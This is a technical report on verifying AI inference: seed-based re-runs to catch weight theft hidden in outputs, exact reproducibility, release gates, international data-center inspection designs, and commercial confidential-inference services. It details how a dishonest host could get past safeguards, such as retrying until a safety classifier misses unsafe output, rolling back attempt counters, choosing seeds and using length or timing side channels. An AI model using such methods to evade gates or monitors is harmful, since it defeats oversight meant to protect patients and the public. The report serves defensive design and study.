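
### Re-running an answer from its seed

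A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software then picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a *seed*, a number that determines all the random draws. In vLLM, the choice works like this:

total(token) = score(token) + temperature × noise(token, seed)

The server adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the weights, prompt, settings and seed can work out which token an honest server would have picked.

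Suppose "begin" scores 5.0 and "start" scores 4.6, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so an honest server writes "start". If an attacker has to write "begin" to send a 0, the re-run exposes the change. Without the seed, either word would look reasonable.

The verification server gives the model the prompt and the logged answer together, and a single pass produces the scores at every position, each based on the text the customer received. If the server generated its own answer instead, one different word would change everything after it. Models also process existing text about three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

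Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed the same method at the same time, mainly to catch hosts that run a degraded model. When the verifier knew the seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test reliably detected 4-bit rounding of the model's weights within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. The test can also reveal honest mistakes. *DiFR* mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

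In a more sensitive method, the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal state with each answer. In tests, two tokens were then enough to detect the 4-bit model. However, the record shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A host could change a prescription from 5 mg to 50 mg, run the model over the altered text and send a genuine record. The seed test would probably flag the 50, unless the model had come close to generating it anyway.

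### Why honest servers disagree

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces. How it splits them depends on the hardware, the software and the *batch size*, the number of requests it is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but it can change which token is chosen when two scores are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, only one next token ever appeared, and at almost all the others, two did.

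An attacker can exploit these near-ties, since honest rounding could produce either token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to remove most of this freedom. The results are repeatable if the host records its hardware type, the exact weights, how it divides the model among processors, its software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

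Repeated runs under the same conditions agreed to the last bit, except for a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced how several kinds of NVIDIA chip perform the arithmetic of a small model's building blocks. With such tools, a checker can require a re-run to match exactly instead of deciding how much difference to allow. The program doesn't yet handle models that use only part of their weights for each token, as most leading models do, but repeated runs of several such models on real chips also matched exactly.

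### How much an attacker can still hide

Rinberg and colleagues' method allows for rounding. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest server with the same seed would have been to produce it, and flags the token if the likelihood falls below a threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose among the tokens that pass. Choosing among *k* tokens can convey at most log₂(*k*) bits, so for a whole answer:

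hidden bits ≤ log₂(k₁) + log₂(k₂) + log₂(k₃) + …

Here k₁ is the number of tokens that pass at the first position, k₂ the number at the second, and so on. A position where only one token passes carries no hidden information. If two tokens pass at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, a 500-token answer can hide at most 10 bits. Without the check, an attacker could choose any token in the vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 in all. The limit holds for any code the attacker uses, because it depends only on how many tokens pass at each position.

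A stricter threshold leaves the attacker fewer choices but flags more honest tokens. The likelihood estimates were also imperfect, and in tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B they gave about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, which labels a low-likelihood token "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices before any noise is added, and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff of eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

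The tests covered four open models and used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

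The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract says it is below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions says 10⁻²% (0.01%). The text of the results section gives no figure, but the paper's plots measure the rate in percent, so 0.01% seems more likely. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.01% would cause at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would do so in over 99%.

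The 200-fold slowdown figure is also based on ordinary prompts. An attacker could search for prompts that produce many near-ties, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much this would help. The figure is a good estimate for normal traffic but risky to treat as a guarantee against a patient attacker.

### What the defense assumes

The limit on hidden information depends on several conditions:

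- **No side channels.** The attacker must not be able to signal through anything except the text, such as the timing of answers. Every outgoing message must also belong to an incoming one.
- **A complete log.** If the server could send an answer that the log missed, or alter the log afterwards, it could leak the weights that way.
- **Private random sampling.** An attacker who knew which answers the verification server would pick could hide data in the others.
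- **A safe verification server.** It has to run honestly, and it holds another copy of the weights. It only needs to send out verdicts, so the company can restrict its connection tightly.
- **A seed the attacker can't choose.** An attacker who controlled the seed could try many until the honest answer happened to contain the right bits, and the re-run would then match perfectly. The paper's main threat model lets outside users set the seed, but its appendix rules this out. A real system should follow the appendix.

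The sampling itself takes little work. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. One suspicious answer would be weak evidence because it could be a false alarm, but 12,460 checks would almost certainly include at least 100 answers that carry hidden data.

The log is a problem for privacy because the verification server must be able to read the prompts and answers in it. This conflicts with designs in which only the consumer and a protected program can decrypt them.

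### Catching a leak or preventing it

Rinberg and colleagues say their system detects theft but doesn't prevent it. Detection is often enough for stolen weights, because leaking a terabyte at two kilobytes per answer takes 500 million answers, even if the attacker can use every bit of the text. A company that notices after a day can isolate the server before the accomplice has much of the model. But in the two cases that run through this report, a single answer is enough to do the harm, so detecting it afterward is too late.

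| Harm | Answers needed | What a check after release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Hundreds of millions | Stop the theft partway |
| A dose that the host changed | One | Protect the patient, if the pharmacy waits for the result |
| Hazardous instructions | One | Nothing, since someone has already read them |

Re-running also doesn't test whether an answer is safe, so the logging point would need a release gate to stop exploit code or a wrong dose that the model itself wrote. Even with a gate, whoever controls the server could already have read the text.

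Rinberg and colleagues mention that a company could hold each answer until the verification server approves it, and generate a new one if the answer fails. They don't estimate how much computing this would add, but a rough calculation is possible using Cankaya's figure for an average request, about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. If generating a token takes three to five times as much computing as reading one, re-running every request would add about 70% to 85%. For a prompt of only 100 tokens, it would add 20% to 40%. Checking one answer in a thousand would add less than 0.1%.

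Readers would also have to wait for the complete answer. False alarms would block legitimate answers, whereas they only take up staff time when the check comes afterwards. Even at the lower false-positive rate, about one long answer in 20 would need a second attempt. Each retry also gives a compromised server another answer to choose from, so the company would have to limit retries. Exact re-runs of the kind Cankaya describes would remove most false alarms, which makes them more valuable for blocking than for spot checks.

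As with streamed answers, a pharmacy can read the draft prescription immediately but wait to dispense anything until the verification server has signed a receipt. The server would have to re-run every prescription, since random checks would probably miss a single altered dose. Prescriptions are short and valuable enough to make this worthwhile.

Holding back output until a second machine has repeated the work is an old idea in computer security. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small separate chip sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The chip repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases results only if they agree. The design took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but it checks an ordinary processor, and nobody has built an equivalent for a large language model.

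### When the host owns the building

Rinberg and colleagues assume that someone honest controls the network around the server. A host that owns the whole data center could get around this by running an extra cable that bypasses the logging point. Cankaya addresses the hardest form of this problem in a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. In the paper's scenario, two rival governments have agreed to restrict AI, and each wants to check the other's data centers. Neither trusts the other's chips or wants to reveal its own models or its users' data.

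The proposed system would work as follows:

1. *Network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, sit on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside. They hash everything that passes.
2. Only the signed hashes go to the inspecting government. The owner gets a copy of the same signal and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the taps send nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the original data.
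4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. Those computers re-run the work and check whether it followed the agreed rules. Each side provides a machine that it trusts, and a third party provides another. A short verdict leaves the room only if all the machines agree.

The owner can't present different data later, because it would not match the hashes. Both sides also have to trust some of the same equipment, but the design limits this to parts without any digital logic. For example, the device that copies the signal in step 2 can be two glass fibers fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

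The re-runs need fast AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. A small trusted computer therefore gives the fast chip only the inputs and withholds the claimed output, so a rigged chip can't simply repeat the expected result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds a gateway that removes signals hidden in message timing or technical headers, which a later re-run could not detect. In a related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, all traffic goes through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. Inspectors then measure how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The unpredicted part sets an upper limit on how much a cheater could have hidden, much like Rinberg and colleagues' limit.

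### What random inspection can deter

The MIRI system inspects data after the fact, so it relies on deterrence. A government that cheats on an agreement it has signed wants to hide the cheating, and one failed inspection could expose it. If 3,000 random checks all come back clean, the inspectors can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the records are false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center.

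That protects well against a secret training program, which needs a lot of computing, but poorly against a single forbidden answer. The same difference applies to side channels, which are hidden signals such as radio waves or fluctuations on power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep these signals below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, while a page of hazardous instructions would take less than half a minute.

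The inspectors also need to recognize forbidden uses in the data they re-run. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but whoever wrote the data could include text designed to mislead them.

### How close the MIRI system is to working

Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Some parts are already in commercial use, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies have long used. Others, including the exact re-runs, exist only as research. The backup plan would replace re-runs with cryptographic proofs if Cankaya comes to consider those proofs mature enough.

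No one has yet built a tamper-resistant device that strips hidden signals from network traffic with fixed circuits instead of reprogrammable ones. It is also unclear how much of a data center's outgoing traffic could be explained by re-runs, because much of it has nothing to do with answering prompts. The two sides would need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was cheating or a fault, since treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

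Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checking data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system also needs guards, sensors and regular physical inspections. Two governments might accept these requirements, but a pharmacy could hardly demand them from a company that rents it a chatbot.

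## What can a dishonest host still do when every check works?

The host can still do a good deal of harm when nobody has broken the chip, the gate runs the code that the pharmacy expects, and every signature is valid. It controls the gate's power and network connection, so it decides whether the gate runs, how many times it runs, and which results are sent out and when. It can also watch the encrypted traffic.

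### Withholding and delay

No gate can make a host deliver an output. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), explained why by asking which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way, and so does a release gate. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without knowing how other runs would have gone.
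- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. A safety property requires that some particular bad thing never happens. "No unapproved draft leaves the machine" is one, because a run has broken the rule as soon as an unapproved draft gets out. "Every approved draft eventually reaches the pharmacy" is not, because a missing draft might still arrive later, so there is no step at which the monitor can find a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

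Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Every approved draft arrives within an hour" is a safety property, because once a draft is late, nothing that happens afterward can fix it. But a monitor can't enforce this rule, since it would have to stop time before the hour ran out. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps is enforceable, because the monitor can halt the program before it reaches the limit. Halting the program would satisfy the rule but still leave the patient without medicine. Stopping a program never breaks a rule of this kind, so a host that unplugs the machine complies with every rule its gate enforces.

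A more capable gate could resend a lost draft, but every copy would travel over the host's network, so the pharmacy has to enforce the deadline with its own clock. If no valid receipt arrives within an hour, the pharmacy's system can contact the prescriber or try another host. Any pharmacy that refuses unapproved drafts needs a fallback like this, because a host can block every prescription even if it can't forge any.

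A dishonest host can also profit by delaying outputs. Grigor and colleagues assume that whoever runs an agent may see its outputs, hold them back and reorder them. The operator of a trading agent could read a decision to buy, buy first, and then deliver the decision with a valid proof. An expiry date limits how long the operator can wait, but a few seconds may be enough to trade first.

### Showing only some of the approved outputs

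Grigor and colleagues distinguish authentication from *host-independent autonomy*. Authentication means that each output the consumer sees came from the declared agent. Host-independent autonomy also requires that the host can't significantly influence the agent by covert means, such as suppressing outputs or manipulating their timing. Their system, VET, achieves authentication, and they describe autonomy as a goal for future work.

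Suppose that several drugs would suit a patient, and the model proposes brand X in 30% of its drafts. The maker of brand X pays the host, which runs the same request up to ten times and forwards the first draft that names brand X. The chance of getting at least one is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

The right model wrote the draft, the gate correctly approved it, and the receipt is valid. The evidence of bias is in the drafts the host threw away, so the pharmacy can't find it by examining the receipt more closely.

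To choose this way, the host has to know which drafts name brand X. VET's operator reads everything, so it can choose freely. If the protected machine encrypts each draft to the pharmacy's key, the host can only guess at a draft's contents from its length. Encrypting the output therefore helps with acceptance control as well as privacy.

Preventing the host from reading the outputs doesn't help when the host can choose which ones to withhold from their order alone. If the assistant drafts a dose of 5 mg on Monday and corrects it to 2 mg on Tuesday after a blood test, the host can deliver Monday's draft and drop Tuesday's without reading either.

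### Trying until the gate makes a mistake

A host can also repeat a request to get something past the gate that the gate should have blocked. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe examples in the tests by Jin and colleagues. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five unsafe outputs gets through is:

1 − 0.54^5 ≈ 95%

The same formula gives the risk for better gates:

| Share of unsafe outputs caught | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
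|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

These figures cover only tries in which the model produces something unsafe. If one draft in 100 contains a dangerous dose, the host has about a 2% chance of getting one past the weakest gate in the table with five drafts, and about a 99% chance with a thousand. A host that owns the machine can easily run that many.

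In practice, a gate's mistakes are not independent. If it catches one version of a recipe, it will probably catch another that differs by a few words, so simple repetition works less well than the table suggests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than independent attempts would. The table is a reasonable starting point for limiting attempts. It also shows that a limit is pointless when the gate misses 46% of unsafe outputs, because even one attempt is too likely to succeed.

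### Fixing the seed in advance

Repeating a request is useful to the host because the model's output is partly random. If the protected program derives the random seed from the pharmacy's order number, a second run should produce the same draft. The host can't choose the order number, because the pharmacy issues it. It also can't reword the request to get a different draft, because the pharmacy compares the request's hash with its own copy.

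This requires the consumer to supply the number and measured code to use it. Tsyrulnikov warns that a consumer generally can't check a seed written in a receipt by running the model again, so the consumer has to rely on the measured code.

The host could also exploit the rounding differences between runs, because it controls how many requests the processor handles together. It could rerun a prescription alongside different traffic and sometimes get a different draft from the same seed. The protected program can prevent this by always processing prescriptions in batches of the same size, though this is somewhat slower.

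A fixed seed does little to protect the hazardous-instructions model, because the host can pose as a customer, write its own prompts, and get a new answer just by changing a word.

### Counting attempts

A limit on attempts works no matter what the host changes between attempts, as long as the host can't reset the count by rolling the machine back. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps its count on disk. If an attacker crashes the machine and restores an earlier copy of the disk, the program can't distinguish this from an ordinary power cut, because the crash wiped its memory.

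Some processors have a counter that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how programs in Intel's SGX use one to recognize old files. For a release gate, the procedure would be:

1. Before each attempt, the program raises the hardware counter by one.
2. It encrypts its records together with the new counter value and saves them to disk.
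3. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the hardware counter. If the file's value is lower, the file is old and the program refuses to run.

Moving the program to another machine could undo this, because the counter there starts at zero. The paper's own system, TALOS, carries the old value along and adds it:

effective count = value carried over + new machine's counter

If the old value doesn't load correctly, the program terminates.

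Other machines can replace the hardware counter. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes a way for a group of protected machines to restore a restarted member's data without any special counter or durable disk. Chu and colleagues copy a machine's disk writes to a backup and restore from it after a crash, without changing the application. In most tests this added at most 19% to running time, but a simulated mail server, which constantly forces data onto the disk, took 2.7 times as long to respond. A gate that saves its count before every attempt behaves more like the mail server, but the delay hardly matters when the model needs seconds to write a draft.

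At least one copy has to survive, so the pharmacy should keep one on a machine the host doesn't control. The backups need protection too. *Chimera* (2026), which covers groups of protected machines that decide by vote, points out that a rollback can erase a machine's record of its vote, and the machine may then vote again.

The program also has to save the count before it reveals the result. Chu and colleagues show that if it doesn't wait for the count to reach the disk, an attacker can crash the machine before the count is saved and get a guess that isn't counted, without rolling anything back. They also distinguish between systems that recover from a rollback and those that only detect it and stop. For a release gate, detection is nearly as good as recovery, since the host can stop the service anyway.

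Finally, someone has to decide what each limit on attempts applies to. The pharmacy can allow one draft, or perhaps two, per order number. Customers of the hazardous-instructions model have no order numbers, so the gate has to count attempts by account. The model's owner should issue the accounts, because a host that can create them can get around the limit by creating more.

### Numbering the receipts

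Numbered receipts can reveal that the host has held back outputs. Tsyrulnikov's receipt format includes a sequence number that should rise by one with each receipt. A pharmacy that gets receipts 41, 42 and 45 knows that two are missing and can ask why.

But the host has several ways to avoid leaving a gap:

- It can withhold the latest receipts. If it drops everything after 45, the numbers up to 45 are still complete.
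- It can restart the program, because in Tsyrulnikov's format the numbers then begin again.
- It can blame the gap on other customers if they all share one series of numbers.

The remedies are a separate series for each pharmacy and a counter that survives restarts. To detect numbers missing from the end of the series, the pharmacy could send a nonce each evening and have the gate sign it together with the latest number. The host could block that message too, but the pharmacy would then know something was wrong.

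Tsyrulnikov notes that a log nobody can secretly edit still can't detect a receipt that was never submitted to it. Publishing the receipts in such a log therefore also requires a further rule, such as mandatory submission or a counter.

The pharmacy should want to know if five drafts were refused before the sixth passed, but Kamimura (2026) observes that an AI system's refusals usually leave no record that an outsider can verify. Kamimura's draft standard specifies how to record refusals and requires every attempt to be linked to its outcome, so that an auditor can notice if one is missing.

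For a single prescription, a simpler option is for the gate to write the number of attempts on the receipt. The pharmacy could then refuse anything marked "attempt 6" without collecting the other five receipts. The gate would still need a count that the host can't rewind. The number also helps only a consumer who refuses suspicious outputs, so it doesn't protect against hazardous instructions.

### What length and timing give away

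Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for the encryption that web services normally use:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

"50 mg" is one character longer than "5 mg". If two drafts are otherwise identical, a host that can't read either of them can still tell from their lengths which has the higher dose, and forward that one. It can also recognize a refusal if the gate always sends the same refusal text.

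Streaming reveals much more because, as with the AEGIS relay, the host can see the timing of every piece and work out the length of the token inside. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that if a piece holds several tokens, the host can work out only their total length.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether such patterns reveal what a conversation is about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. On a scale where 100% means finding every money-laundering conversation without a false alarm, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. They estimate that even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could pick out a fifth of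 those conversations on these 17 models with no false alarms. They extrapolated this estimate from a test in which such conversations were much more common, so real traffic may be harder to classify.

Their attacker only listens on the network, as an internet provider might. A host can learn more because it also sees how long its processors work on each request. This information could reveal a patient's illness. The leak matters less for containment if the gate holds each answer until it has approved the whole text.

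McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding to each piece, sending five tokens at a time, and mixing in fake messages. Each defense lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on the models they highlight, and fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding. McDonald and Bar Or think it probably makes the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that.

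A stronger defense is to make every message the same size and send messages at a fixed rate. Schneider's analysis supports such a rule. A monitor can enforce "every reply is exactly 4,096 bytes", which guarantees that the length reveals nothing. It can't enforce the less strict rule "the length reveals nothing" directly, because it sees only one run, and whether a 312-byte reply reveals anything depends on how long the other possible replies would have been.

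A prescription service could follow that rule with little overhead by padding each draft to 4,096 bytes and sending it 30 seconds after the request. To hide how long the processors are busy, it would also have to generate the same number of tokens each time and discard the extra ones. The overhead would be much greater for a chatbot, since every short answer would take as long and use as much computation as the longest one allowed.

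## Who makes the consumer check, and what is in use today?

An approval receipt protects people only if the pharmacy refuses prescriptions that arrive without one. The refusal can come from the consumer's own software, from an institution that acts only on outputs with evidence attached, or from a regulator. Software that refuses automatically is already widely used to protect users' privacy, but it doesn't judge answers. Institutional and legal requirements are mostly prototypes and recommendations.

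### Software that refuses for the user

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes its server software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running a logged version. The phone makes this check automatically, so users can't forget to do it. Google and Meta also run private AI clouds, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post. The post warns that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

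Apple's design places most of that trust in Apple itself. *OpenPcc* points out that Apple designs the chips, runs the authority that certifies them and operates the service. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. The design should therefore work much better against a rogue employee than against the company. Outsiders can inspect the logged software but can't rebuild it from source, because Apple has published only part of the code.

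The Canadian company Cohere splits up the trust more. In September 2026 it launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for one customer, as reported by Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. The customer runs a small proxy program on its own computers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes what the proxy does:

1. It asks the server for evidence about its processors and software. On AMD machines it sends a nonce and checks the main processor's evidence itself, while NVIDIA's service compares the graphics processor with known-good values. On Intel machines, an Intel service does the checking and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes.
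2. It compares the result with a list of approved measurements. On AMD machines it downloads new lists itself, and installs one only if it carries a valid signature tied to a public log.
3. If anything fails, it refuses the connection. Otherwise it encrypts the prompt to a key that the attestation covers.

Each response also comes with an attestation certificate, which the customer's application can check before relying on the response. The certificate covers the hardware, the software and the list of approved measurements. It contains no verdict on the response, so it is not an approval receipt.

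The client in *OpenPcc* also checks the server before it encrypts the prompt.

None of these systems checks whether an answer is safe, so a pharmacy could use any of them and still receive an answer that gives ten times the correct dose. But the same mechanism could enforce a release gate. If the approved list contained only software with a built-in gate, the proxy would refuse any server without one. That would work for a pharmacy, which wants unsafe answers blocked, but a customer who wants exploit code could replace the proxy with one that skips the check.

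### Checking for misuse without reading the conversation

Private inference makes misuse harder to investigate, because the company's staff can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a separate system the company is building for this, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing safeguards judge each interaction alone, while the new system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as someone repeatedly probing the safeguards. It reports only the type and severity of the problem to OpenAI. A customer who thinks the system made a mistake can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

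Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that such tools can improve both privacy and safety. That seems plausible, but a customer can't judge how good the safety check is by verifying the encryption.

Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends its alerts directly to the customer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report. This should help a company catch an employee who misuses the model, but it is much less useful if the company itself is misusing it.

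### When the caller has to remember to check

Some services let the caller decide whether to check the server. Phala's *Private Inference* offers software that compares the server's measurement with a list of approved values, but only if the caller supplies that list. Callers can also skip this software and send an ordinary request.

Phala had a breach in November 2026, which Miller (2026) describes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched whether anyone used them. The router OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware protection, and the attack also involved a break-in through Phala's monitoring dashboard. An outside developer had reported similar problems before.

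OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's business, and sent none after November 11. This was a strong penalty from an intermediary with far more bargaining power than any single user, but it came after the breach. A rule that refused unattested servers could have kept prompts from reaching the one involved.

Checking the attestation would not have been enough at NEAR AI, another provider. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker ran malicious code inside its protected environment by combining a bug in NEAR's proxy with a control function that had no password. The approved software was flawed, although the hardware worked as intended. Volunteers who reviewed every new version had noticed the missing password in August, but they missed both steps the attacker used.

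Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness at Venice, which resells private inference. Venice's server rewrites the field that specifies which key should encrypt the answer, so an insider could substitute their own key and read the answers.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on, from 2025, and of no program that pays outsiders to find bugs in them. Each customer benefits from an audit even if someone else pays for it, which probably explains why so few have paid for one.

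### An institution that acts only on evidence

A second approach is to put the check where an output becomes an action. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies this to AI systems that plan changes to genomes. Its program examines each plan and allows it, flags it for review or refuses it. The program also issues a *design passport*, a signed record that travels with the plan. A laboratory that carries out designs for others could refuse any plan without a valid passport.

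US policy has included screening of DNA orders by manufacturers since 2024. There are only recommendations for the earlier stage, when someone designs the change. For example, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends signing information about each design so that others can trace it.

*BioFirewall* comes with a temporary signing key, held by the same program that screens the plans. A passport signed with that key is marked as such in its signed text, so the laboratory's software can recognize and reject it. However, nothing in the release makes the laboratory do this. In the paper's words, "refusing an unauthenticated passport is a deployer obligation".

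The temporary key is also a shared secret, so anyone who can verify a passport with it can forge one. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say a real deployment needs a separate signing service, a verifier that can't sign, and a way to revoke keys, none of which they have built. An administrator can also rewrite the log unless someone else keeps a copy of its latest hash. As released, the system may restrain a careless or manipulated AI agent, but a dishonest host could approve its own plans.

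An institution will also want to know how often the check blocks legitimate work. *BioFirewall* refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If those plans were independent tests, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1%

But the plans came from only three templates. Treating each template as a single test gives a very different limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

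Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report both figures. A laboratory should test the system on its own plans before making passports compulsory, because staff whose work it wrongly blocks will look for ways around it.

A pharmacy is in a better position to enforce such a rule because it could lose its license. Enforcement would be harder if each supplier of AI assistants used a different kind of evidence. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, announced a shared format called TRACE, developed with AMD, Intel and others. A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies that governed it and the tools it used. With a common format, a pharmacy could write one checker instead of five, but it would still need a reason to use the checker.

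### What a regulator can require

The EU's AI Act gives regulators one opportunity to demand evidence. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled setting for testing AI systems before they go on the market. The authority in charge must provide written proof of what happened there. The Act doesn't specify the technology for this, and Duddu and colleagues designed *KNOX* to supply it.

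*KNOX* blocks any agent action that is not on a list drawn up for the task, and keeps a signed record for regulators. The list also includes which regulations apply and when the agent must stop. A fixed AI model checks whether each action complies with privacy law. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time.

Article 57 obliges governments to provide a sandbox but doesn't oblige companies to use it. Duddu and colleagues hope that keeping the model's weights secret will persuade companies to take part. A sandbox also covers only testing before release, so a company could pass with the monitor in place and then sell the system without it. *KNOX* doesn't defend against physical attacks, so a regulator should choose who hosts the test instead of letting the company use its own server.

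The best-known legal thresholds offer little help once a model is on the market. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that these thresholds do not cover *inference*, the running of a trained model. Crossing one does not require a developer to prove that any later answer passed a gate.

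Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. To test this, Ansari considers four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company running the model, the user and anyone who retrains the model), each at three levels of skill.

| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
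|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| TEE attestation | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

One researcher rated the mechanisms and judged none adequate against a company with the resources of a state. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The ratings suggest that a law requiring only an output filter would do little about a dishonest host, which could install the filter and then switch it off. The law should require an attestation that covers the filter.

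### What the large providers offer in December 2026

Ansari rates TEE attestation as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion. The rating is based on the companies' documents as of May 22, 2026, when none of the four providers let customers attest the machine that answered an ordinary request to its models.

| Provider | May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
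|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No documented confidential inference | Testing with a small group of businesses |
| Anthropic | No documented confidential inference | A published design, but apparently no product |
| Google | Protected machines for rent, but no attestation for model requests through Vertex AI | Apparently unchanged for Vertex AI |
| Amazon | Protected machines for rent, but no attestation for model requests through Bedrock | Apparently unchanged for Bedrock |

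The main change is OpenAI's test, which Sam Altman announced on November 25. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted in attested hardware that OpenAI's engineers can't see into. The company has given no date for general release. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, another Chinese news report, it also hasn't disclosed how the system works technically. So Ansari's finding is out of date for a few of OpenAI's customers, but it still seems to describe what an ordinary pharmacy can buy from these four companies.

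Ansari blames the delay on the providers' product decisions, not on missing technology. Cohere's launch supports this, since Cohere built its service from chips that anyone can buy.

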